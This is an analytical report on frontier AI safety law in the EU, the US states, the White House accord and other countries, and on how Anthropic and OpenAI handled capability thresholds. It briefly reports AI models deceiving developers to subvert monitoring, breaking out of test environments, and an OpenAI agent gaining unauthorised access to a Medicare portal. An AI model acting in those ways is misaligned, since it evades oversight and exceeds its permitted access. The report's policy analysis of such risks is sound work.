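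Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, believes the AI Office already has the legal powers it needs but lacks enough political backing, resources and expertise. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, warns that a provider can respond to an incident by saying that it has fixed the problem or shut the model down and moved to another. Pandit suggests checking whether companies have kept their commitments under the Code and spelling out what regulators could require, such as cutting a model's internet access until the provider has solved its safety problems.

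### Who decides what is acceptable?

The provider still makes the initial decision about how much risk is acceptable. Neither the Act nor the Code sets a maximum probability of catastrophe, and two signatories can define different risk tiers for the same danger. If one accepts a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack and the other accepts only 1 in 10,000, both can follow every step of the Code.

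But the provider does not have the final say, because the AI Act requires it to mitigate systemic risk as well as follow its own framework. Even if a company applied its own rules perfectly, the Commission can find the framework too weak, question the reasons for a tier, test the model independently and request stronger countermeasures. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, a developer that follows a weak framework has largely complied with the law.

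In a dispute with a company, the Commission could use experts to show that a safety margin was missing or that a test gave the model too little computing power. It would be much harder to prove that a 1-in-1,000 risk is too high, because the law contains no number and nobody can estimate the risk precisely. The company could challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

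The Commission could also set a standard without winning such a case. Before requesting measures, it may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding. For example, if OpenAI or Anthropic promised to keep certain models isolated from the internet during tests, the Commission could enforce that promise without first proving what level of risk is acceptable.

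## What do the United States and other countries require?

No US federal law requires AI companies to reduce catastrophic risk. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws, and six companies have signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump. These rules mainly require companies to publish their safety policies and follow them. The European Commission can tell a provider that its safeguards are too weak, but none of the American rules clearly gives an official that power.

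### Whom SB 53 covers, and which dangers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, came first and was the pattern for the other two. The law (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by improving an older model in small steps.

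Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers of frontier models must publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause names only large developers, so the attorney general apparently cannot fine a small one under this act. Revenue is a poor guide to danger, since a well-funded start-up can train a powerful model before it sells anything. The legislature acknowledged in the act that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that the state might then need another law.

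SB 53 treats a foreseeable and material risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in share prices does not count as damage. The model must also contribute to the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

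This definition leaves out some large harms. If a criminal gang closely supervised a model while it attacked a power grid, the attack would not count as catastrophic on a plain reading, even if it caused billions of dollars in damage. A million small frauds would not count either, whatever their total cost, because no single one is large enough. The definition also omits manipulation of public opinion, which the EU's Code of Practice covers.

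The definition is stricter than the companies' own policies in one respect. It excludes danger from information that is already publicly available in much the same form, but only if the information is available from "a source other than a foundation model". A company can therefore use this exclusion to argue that its model merely repeats a textbook, but not that a competitor's model gives the same answer.

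### What a company must publish

A large developer must publish a framework that covers ten topics. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the countermeasures it applies when an assessment calls for them, and how it reviews the thresholds and countermeasures before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover outside assessments, protection of unreleased weights, serious incidents, internal governance, the use of recognised standards, changes to the framework, and risks from internal use, including a model getting around the company's oversight.

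The act requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each of ten topics, none of which is halting development. The developer must explain its approach to countermeasures and how it sets thresholds, but the act does not require any particular countermeasure or threshold.

A large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule. California's law is clearer than the EU's on internal use, because lawyers still dispute how far the AI Act applies before a model goes on the market.

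Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. If they do, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about their compliance with the framework, but reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

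A company must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The act does not distinguish between changes that strengthen the framework and changes that weaken it.

### Keeping a weak promise and breaking a strong one

The company must publish its framework and comply with it. A hypothetical company, Alder, promises in its framework to run a biology test before each release and, if the model scores above 90%, to "consider further safeguards as appropriate". Its new model scores 95%. A committee meets for an hour, considers adding a filter, decides against it and approves the release. Alder has complied with its framework, but novices can now get substantial help with a known pathogen from its model.

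Birch promises that it will not release a model with such a score until outside testers have attacked its safeguards for 500 hours without finding a reliable way past them. Its model also scores 95%. The testers find nothing in 450 hours, and Birch releases the model on schedule without the remaining 50 hours of testing.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Promise after a high score | Consider further safeguards | 500 hours of attacks by outside testers before release |
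| What the company did | Considered a filter and rejected it | 450 hours of attacks, then release |
| Protection against misuse | None added | Strong, as far as the tests can show |
| Position under SB 53 | Probably complies | Has broken its framework |

SB 53 holds each company to the level of safety it chose and sets no minimum. California could therefore seek a penalty from Birch, even though Birch's model is almost certainly safer than Alder's. Alder has complied as long as its framework covers the ten topics and the company describes its test and its decision truthfully.

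Birch could also have easily avoided a violation by changing 500 hours to 450 before the release and publishing the new framework within 30 days, with the explanation that it now considered 450 hours enough. The act does not require the justification to be good. A company therefore violates the act if it ignores or forgets its rule, but not if it weakens the rule in time and discloses the change.

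Alder still faces some legal risk. If it had claimed to have "robust safeguards", the attorney general could call that a materially misleading statement. SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, so victims of an attack could sue Alder for negligence and use the record of that one-hour meeting as evidence. A court might also decide that a promise only to consider safeguards does not describe an approach to applying them. But a lawsuit over an attack would come after people had died, and the argument about wording is far from certain to succeed.

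The act does not make due care a duty, and the legislature seems to have left it out deliberately. "It is the intent of the Legislature to create more transparency," the act's findings state, adding that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care.

A law that penalizes companies for breaking commitments but not for failing to make them gives their lawyers a reason to keep commitments to a minimum. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep some commitments in voluntary policies outside their legal frameworks, which fits this pattern but does not prove that the law caused it. Companies also face some pressure to commit to more, because staff, customers and journalists can now compare their frameworks.

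The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in that much in about 13 minutes. The act does not define how to count violations, so a safeguard that stayed off for 90 days might be one violation or 90. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a large company, a public finding that it had broken its own safety policy would probably do more harm than the penalty.

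### Incidents and employees who speak up

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Few events qualify as critical safety incidents. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign state copied the weights of California's most dangerous model, the company would not have to report the theft under this definition until someone was injured or killed. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, but that means the report comes only after the harm has occurred.

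Developers must report one kind of incident even if nobody is injured. This is when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. These reports give useful early warning, but a model could break out of a test environment and into another company's servers without deceiving anyone, and the developer could then fairly argue that it had nothing to report.

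The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office must publish an anonymised summary every year. By the same date, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the act covers, but it is not required to review the definition of an incident.

The protection for employees is stronger. A developer may not punish covered employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. Employees have the same protection if they report activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and they do not need to show that the company broke a rule. An engineer at Alder could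 report the rejected filter, even though Alder's framework permitted the decision.

If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those whom a report accuses.

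The act protects only whistleblowers whose jobs include responsibility for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on the company's payment system and discovers a disabled safeguard is probably not covered. California's general whistleblower law protects that engineer for reporting a violation, but perhaps not for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

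### What New York and Illinois add

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to release a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California's SB 53 has no such ban, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced New York's with duties closely modelled on the California law.

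Under the June bill, Alder would have had to justify its release, because following its own framework would not have been a defence. The word "unreasonable" is vague, but courts apply it routinely in negligence cases, and a company that could not explain why it had rejected an ordinary filter would have had trouble defending itself. Developers objected that nobody could know in advance what a court would find unreasonable for so new a technology. Both points are fair, and the amended law resolves the dispute in the developers' favour.

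New York kept some additions. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, and a repeated violation carries a penalty of up to $3 million. The state is also setting up an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services. If the office reads every framework, it could at least show the public which ones are weakest.

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the act closely mirrors the California and New York laws. The accounting firm KPMG notes that it adds annual independent audits of large developers' compliance, which MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* identifies as the main way Illinois goes further than the other two states.

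An audit requirement goes beyond disclosure because the company must let an outsider check what it did. It also makes violations easier to detect. California's attorney general might never learn about Birch's missing 50 hours unless an employee reported them. An auditor who compared the testers' logs with the framework would probably find them. But the same auditor would pass Alder, because a compliance audit doesn't assess the framework itself.

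The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three laws as an apparently coordinated set, with California contributing transparency, New York the oversight office and Illinois the audits. It argues that together they move American regulation towards something comparable to the EU's AI Act. The paperwork is becoming similar, but the Commission can reject a company's idea of acceptable risk, while the law firm Akerman points out that the Illinois law does not, on its face, empower the state to judge which models are good or bad. Akerman compares the law with securities regulation, which makes companies disclose their finances and leaves investors to decide what to do.

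The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise describes the three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS groups bills in Michigan and Massachusetts with these laws. OpenAI has endorsed this convergence, which it calls "reverse federalism", as the basis for a de facto national standard. Such a standard would add little burden for a company that already publishes a framework.

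Congress could still override the states. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and the Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. If a federal rule on reporting incidents is at least as strict as California's, the state's Office of Emergency Services can let companies follow the federal rule instead.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page agreement on AI safety. Official statements and news reports refer to both a White House Accord on Super Intelligence and a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which appear to be the same document. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) gives "Joint Commitment" as the title of the signed text, and the four commitments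 it quotes match those that *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) attributes to the accord.

Each company promised four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and that ensure models do not hack into systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
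3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The emphasis on hacking followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached systems outside their test environments.

This goes beyond the frameworks of companies such as Meta and xAI, which mentioned no audits in November 2025. Anthropic could probably claim that its arrangement with METR already met the third commitment.

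The accord contains no capability thresholds and never requires a company to delay a model. Auditors assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", which means as the company intended, so an auditor could confirm that a weak monitoring system was working as designed. The Illinois audits have the same limit, but unlike the accord, they have legal force.

The accord originally had no dates. The White House set up a task force to follow up on it, and in October *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force had adopted its charter. On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on a timetable, set out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum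 internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027.

The remaining date, 31 January, is only a target. The companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and the public may wait a long time for a finding, if anyone publishes one.

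The accord sets no consequences for a company that misses a deadline or ignores a commitment. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". According to the text, the government may eventually turn the measures into law, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described them as a start.

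California's law might make some of these promises indirectly enforceable. If a company writes the accord's outside audit or board review into its SB 53 framework, it must comply with that part or risk a penalty. If it falsely announces that its auditor has approved its controls, it may have made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company can avoid both risks by leaving the accord out of its framework and saying little about its progress.

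Reactions to the accord depended largely on what people thought the alternative was. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed a path to self-regulation but noted that the accord left important questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, said that only robust liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. The accord does nothing about liability or the race. It has almost no substance as regulation, although a board committee that reads an honest audit could still change a decision.

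### Duties in other countries

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, imposes a duty to reduce risk much like Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. For systems whose training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and they must monitor and respond to safety incidents. Like Article 55, the act does not specify how far a company must reduce a risk. The science ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation, but the fine for ignoring the order is at most 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

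Under China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a provider that discovers unlawful content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training or similar steps, and report the matter to the authorities. If a user is breaking the law with the service, the provider must warn, restrict or cut off that user and report the violation.

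This duty is clearer than most in the Western frameworks. An event triggers it, the rule lists the required responses, and the provider cannot decide that the risk was acceptable. But the rule was written largely for online content, including political content that the state forbids, and it applies only to services offered to the public in China. It does not cover models that companies use internally, even dangerous ones. It also does not require anyone to act on a test result before harmful content appears.

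Australia plans to combine several kinds of duty. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, describes the government's announcement of 10 November 2026, which followed an incident in June when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Developers of the most advanced models would have to:

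- maintain security during development and use;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- submit their models to independent evaluation;
- report significant incidents rapidly;
- publish their frameworks;
- update their practices as standards change.

Australia would go further than California by making evaluation compulsory, and a new regulator could impose penalties. These are not yet legal duties, despite the headline on Mills's article. The government expects to introduce legislation in early 2027 and has not decided the penalties or exactly which companies the rules will cover. It has also suggested creating a criminal offence for AI companies that fail to prevent harm. The announcement leaves open the important question of whether the regulator could act on a bad evaluation or only receive it.

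Britain relies on voluntary promises, although its AI Security Institute is among the most capable government testers. *Guardrails for growth*, a British committee report of November 2026, found no power to stop a model. If the institute finds a serious flaw, the company therefore decides what to do about it. The most recent voluntary promises are the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held in Scotland. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the companies that accepted them in December.

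### Disclosure first, or standards set by government?

The best argument for starting with disclosure is that lawmakers have little evidence to guide them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers risk entrenching rules that do not work if they act too early and leaving the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence while the technology develops. The companies, which have most of the expertise, design and disclose their own practices, and public bodies check their claims.

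Anthropic's experience supports the worry about early rules, since the company soon dropped or changed several rules from its first policy. If California had written those rules into law in 2023, companies might still be following them.

SB 53 relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they report. State officials can read incident reports and summaries of internal risk, but the act does not give them a right to examine a model, run their own tests or inspect a company's data before they decide to sue. Companies also choose which tests to run, so there will be the least evidence about the risks they decide not to test for. The Carnegie report calls for California to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that the government is told about serious incidents.

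The report also weakens the case for waiting. It notes that in the year after SB 53 passed, models were documented exploiting unknown software flaws and getting into outside databases without permission, risks that had previously been hypothetical. Some of the evidence that the law was supposed to produce has therefore emerged, much of it through accidents. Ziosi and the other contributors accept that SB 53 should not be the last step, but supporters of disclosure need to say what further evidence would justify the next one, because otherwise they could argue for waiting indefinitely.

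Akerman's comparison with securities law shows another difficulty with disclosure. An investor who reads a worrying prospectus can refuse to buy the shares, but reading Alder's framework would not protect people who might die in an epidemic. Disclosure helps them only if someone with influence over the company, such as a large customer, an insurer, a court or a legislature, reads the framework and acts. This sometimes works because companies care about their reputations, but it works least well when a company believes it must release a model quickly to survive.

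Supporters of government standards want the decision to release a model made by someone who does not profit from it. Microsoft took a similar position in December 2026. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for governments to set safety and robustness standards. The test results would inform decisions about which models may be released and with what safeguards.

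Microsoft wants legislators to create these powers before a crisis. A government could first demand information, further tests or stronger safeguards, and then restrict a developer's access to computing power. Microsoft also proposes limits on AI that conducts AI research without meaningful human oversight, with stricter limits as the systems become more autonomous. It argues that some capabilities may become "too consequential to remain subject to unilateral private decision-making". Anthropic reserves such decisions for its chief executive and one other employee.

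Microsoft also has commercial interests, and a testing rule that covers only "frontier-defining" models may burden its competitors more than it burdens Microsoft. The argument could still be right, but this is a reason to examine the proposal's details.

The usual reply is that governments are not competent to do this. Trump made a version of this argument in defending the accord, saying that models are very complex and hard for outsiders "to get into". Officials also have no agreed pass mark to apply. If a regulator set it too low, dangerous models would receive official approval, and if it set it too high, useful medicines and security tools would be delayed. Governments can also abuse the power to block a product, for instance to punish a company that has displeased them.

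OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the US government has resources no company can replicate, including classified intelligence, expertise in weapons and secure computing environments. This argument is convincing for biological weapons and cyberattacks, where officials may know far more than the company about who wants to attack and how. It is much weaker for loss of control, because neither governments nor companies have a reliable test for it.

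Some of the companies' leaders have moved in the same direction. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each published a plan for regulation by July 2026. All three supported independent testing and an American-led body, but they disagreed about how large a role the US government should play. Two months later, their companies signed an accord under which they choose their own auditors. A company gives up little by supporting a future law, so these plans are weaker evidence of commitment than a promise to accept outside testing now would be.

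In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) objects that the dispute focuses too much on developers. Howell argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters just as much, and that developers cannot and should not manage those risks alone. Hospitals and power companies do need better defences, whatever frontier developers do. But a hospital cannot protect a model's weights from theft or decide whether a company should train a more dangerous model, so rules for users cannot replace rules for developers.

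The difficulty of choosing a pass mark is a serious objection to setting a maximum probability of catastrophe in law, but a weaker objection to other standards. A legislature could forbid the release of any model above a stated capability until testers whom the company did not choose had attacked its safeguards. That rule would have delayed Alder's release, and legislators could adopt it without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable. They would still have to decide who must act if the testers get past the safeguards. The government would act under Microsoft's proposal, and Alder would under SB 53.

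## What have companies done when a threshold was reached or came near?

Since 2025, real companies have faced decisions much like Alder's about how to apply their own rules to models that might be dangerous. Most of the public cases come from Anthropic and OpenAI, partly because they publish more about such decisions than most of their competitors.

### Anthropic acts on a doubt

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections. The company's policy required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer show that the model was safely below the threshold, as it had for every earlier model. It could still show this for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which it released the same day with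 weaker protections.

Under Anthropic's rule, doubt was a reason to act, and that decided the case. The rule makes sense because a company can later loosen a filter that turns out to be unnecessary, but it can't undo an attack.

Later models made the precaution look wise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, states that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Less than 16 months earlier, Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out this ability in another model. The company now sells the newer model in two forms. Fable has the full biological and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users.

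Anthropic had also prepared. It had described the layers of defence in October 2024, so it could add them to Opus 4 without delaying the model for months. But it made compliance easier by narrowing its security standard in the same month it had to meet that standard.

TNW reported that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations for the first eleven months. Anthropic had announced the right countermeasure and applied it to its customers, but nobody had checked that it covered all the traffic. A framework that only lists which protections a model needs would not have exposed this gap.

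### OpenAI's High models and the complaint under SB 53

OpenAI reached the same point in biology soon afterwards. In February 2025 it had judged deep research just short of its High threshold. In June it announced that it expected coming models to cross the threshold, and in July it treated ChatGPT agent, a model that can operate a computer for its user, as the first to cross it. It treated GPT-5 the same way in August. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that either model could help a novice make a weapon.

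OpenAI's main countermeasure resembled Anthropic's. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then checked whether an answer was safe to give. OpenAI could also ban users who kept asking for dangerous material. Both companies acted on the same danger without proof, within about two months of each other, and both still released their models.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, alleged that OpenAI had gone ahead without the safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour that its Preparedness Framework requires before large-scale internal use of such a model. The group argued that OpenAI had therefore broken its own framework and, by doing so, violated California's SB 53, which had taken effect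 only a few weeks earlier.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for a model that was High in cybersecurity and could also work on its own for long periods. Its tests had not shown that GPT-5.3-Codex could do so.

OpenAI has a reasonable safety argument for its reading, since a model that loses track of a task after an hour can do less damage on its own than one that works for a week. But a reader of the rule would not have guessed that it contained this second condition, and OpenAI explained it only when it had a model ready for release. The Midas Project therefore seems to have the better argument about what the rule says.

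The difference matters under SB 53 because a court would have to decide what OpenAI's words meant, much as it would with a contract. But the Midas Project could not take that question to court, because only the attorney general can seek a penalty. OpenAI has since designated its separate Frontier Governance Framework under the act, so it would now be harder for a similar complaint about the Preparedness Framework alone to show a violation of state law.

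OpenAI's next case was Astra. In August 2026, the company paused internal work because Astra might have Critical hacking ability. This is the clearest public example of a company stopping work already under way because of a threshold it had written down. However, the pause covered only some activities, and OpenAI itself decided which controls would let them resume.

### What doubling the rate of progress means

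Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research concerns the pace of progress more than any single ability. The fear is that AI will improve AI so quickly that people can no longer check each model before it helps build the next. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the threshold's two conditions in effect from July 2026. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the speed-up must plausibly be due to AI doing the research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

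Doubling the rate of progress does not double the yearly gain. Researchers often measure progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the methods. Suppose this used to grow ninefold a year. At twice the rate, a company makes two years of progress in one, so the yearly gain becomes

9 × 9 = 81.

An acceleration of this size also requires the research itself to speed up by much more. Suppose the original ninefold gain came from three times as much computing power and methods three times as efficient. If computing power keeps growing threefold, better methods must supply the remaining factor of 27 in the 81-fold gain. That means making three years of improvements in methods (3 × 3 × 3) every year. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times the old pace, widened to between 2 and 3 because the exact speed-up is unknown.

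Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and that only labour grows faster. Tripling the pace then takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra settles on roughly ten times, with great uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

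Such self-reports may be unreliable. In 2025 METR found that experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them by 19%. AI models are far better now, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. Cotra's simple model could also be wrong about how much researchers depend on experiments.

If the reasoning is even roughly right, though, the threshold gives a late warning, because AI may already be doing most of the useful work in the company's research by the time overall progress has doubled.

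### From a staff survey to METR's figures

In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold was still whether a model could replace a junior researcher. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher within three months, even with better tools.

A survey like this can reveal problems that a test misses, but the answers of 16 employees are weak evidence for a decision about catastrophic risk. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but rejected Anthropic's argument for it. It criticised the use of the survey and the rigour of the analysis. Anthropic then planned changes to its report, and METR published an updated review that took them into account. The criticism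 therefore improved the public explanation three months after the model went on sale.

Anthropic changed the threshold again before its next *Risk Report* (2026), from August, which lists the new version among the policy changes. The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186 pages, found that Anthropic held it with noticeably less conviction. Anthropic's best task-based tests had again become so easy that they could not distinguish one strong model from another.

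Once the tests were exhausted, the pace of progress became the main evidence. Anthropic's private estimate was just below a factor of two, and Brinsa notes that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement that the factor was not yet two was probably accurate, but it gave the impression that the factor was well below two.

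On 1 September, Anthropic said that the new Mythos 5.1 was well below the level of its human researchers and that its effect on the pace of research was "in line with current trends". External tests by METR were consistent with this. But if the current trend is already twice as steep as the old one, a model can be in line with it even after the company has crossed the threshold.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

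METR published its results on 5 November and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The evidence METR could publish came mainly from Anthropic's index of benchmark scores.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
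| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| An analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Anthropic may also tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case its scores understate how good the models are. Only the first explanation would be a reason to doubt the acceleration.

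The threshold's second condition is just as uncertain. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level. That falls short of doubling on a strict reading, but a reader who gave weight to the word "plausibly" could still conclude that AI had doubled the rate of progress.

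METR thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the early-warning threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. These judgments are compatible because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high. Cotra went further and concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, but this was a personal view, and Cotra had not seen the redacted evidence.

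That evidence would have helped outsiders decide. METR explains that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. He thinks AI could be improving itself with little human help within a year.

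The outcome again depended on the burden of proof, but Anthropic placed it differently this time. In May 2025, it applied its protections to Opus 4 because it could not rule out a danger. By the summer of 2026, it could hardly rule out that AI had doubled the company's pace of progress, yet it reported that the speedup was "not yet" twofold. Under the standard it used for Opus 4, it would have had to treat the threshold as crossed by August.

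### What Anthropic declared in November

Anthropic made the frankest statement in the prospectus for its planned public share sale, where it wrote in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Cotra. American securities law gives companies a strong reason to disclose such a possibility, because investors can sue over a material omission, while readers of a Risk Report have no comparable right.

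"May imminently meet" also means that Anthropic did not declare the threshold crossed. The planned logging of development work, the stronger internal red team and the possible compulsory outside review all depend on that declaration, so announcing that the threshold is close does not start them.

The promises to delay in Appendix A also apply if Anthropic will "soon" have such a model. According to the prospectus, Anthropic may meet a threshold imminently, which seems to satisfy this condition. Whether it must then delay depends on its competitors.

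Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the company's next and most capable public models on 9 November, four days after METR's reviews. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accuses Anthropic of "gaslighting" readers in its system card about its second autonomy threat model, the company's name for the danger from automated research. The charge is hard to prove, because a company can sincerely interpret an estimate of about two, with a range from 1.3 to 3, as just short of the threshold. But if a company can keep interpreting it that way for months while progress speeds up, the threshold does little to force a decision.

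### Did Anthropic delay training or release?

Anthropic's chief executive announced a delay of at least six weeks on 30 November, eleven days after the company's shares began trading. News accounts disagreed about what was delayed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported a pause in the release of the latest model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described a delay to training, despite its headline. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, referred only to training.

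In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic "delayed the pretraining of our next model", moving its start from November to January (passage quoted in full in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, so the model did not yet exist. Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment, and Amodei said it would wait longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

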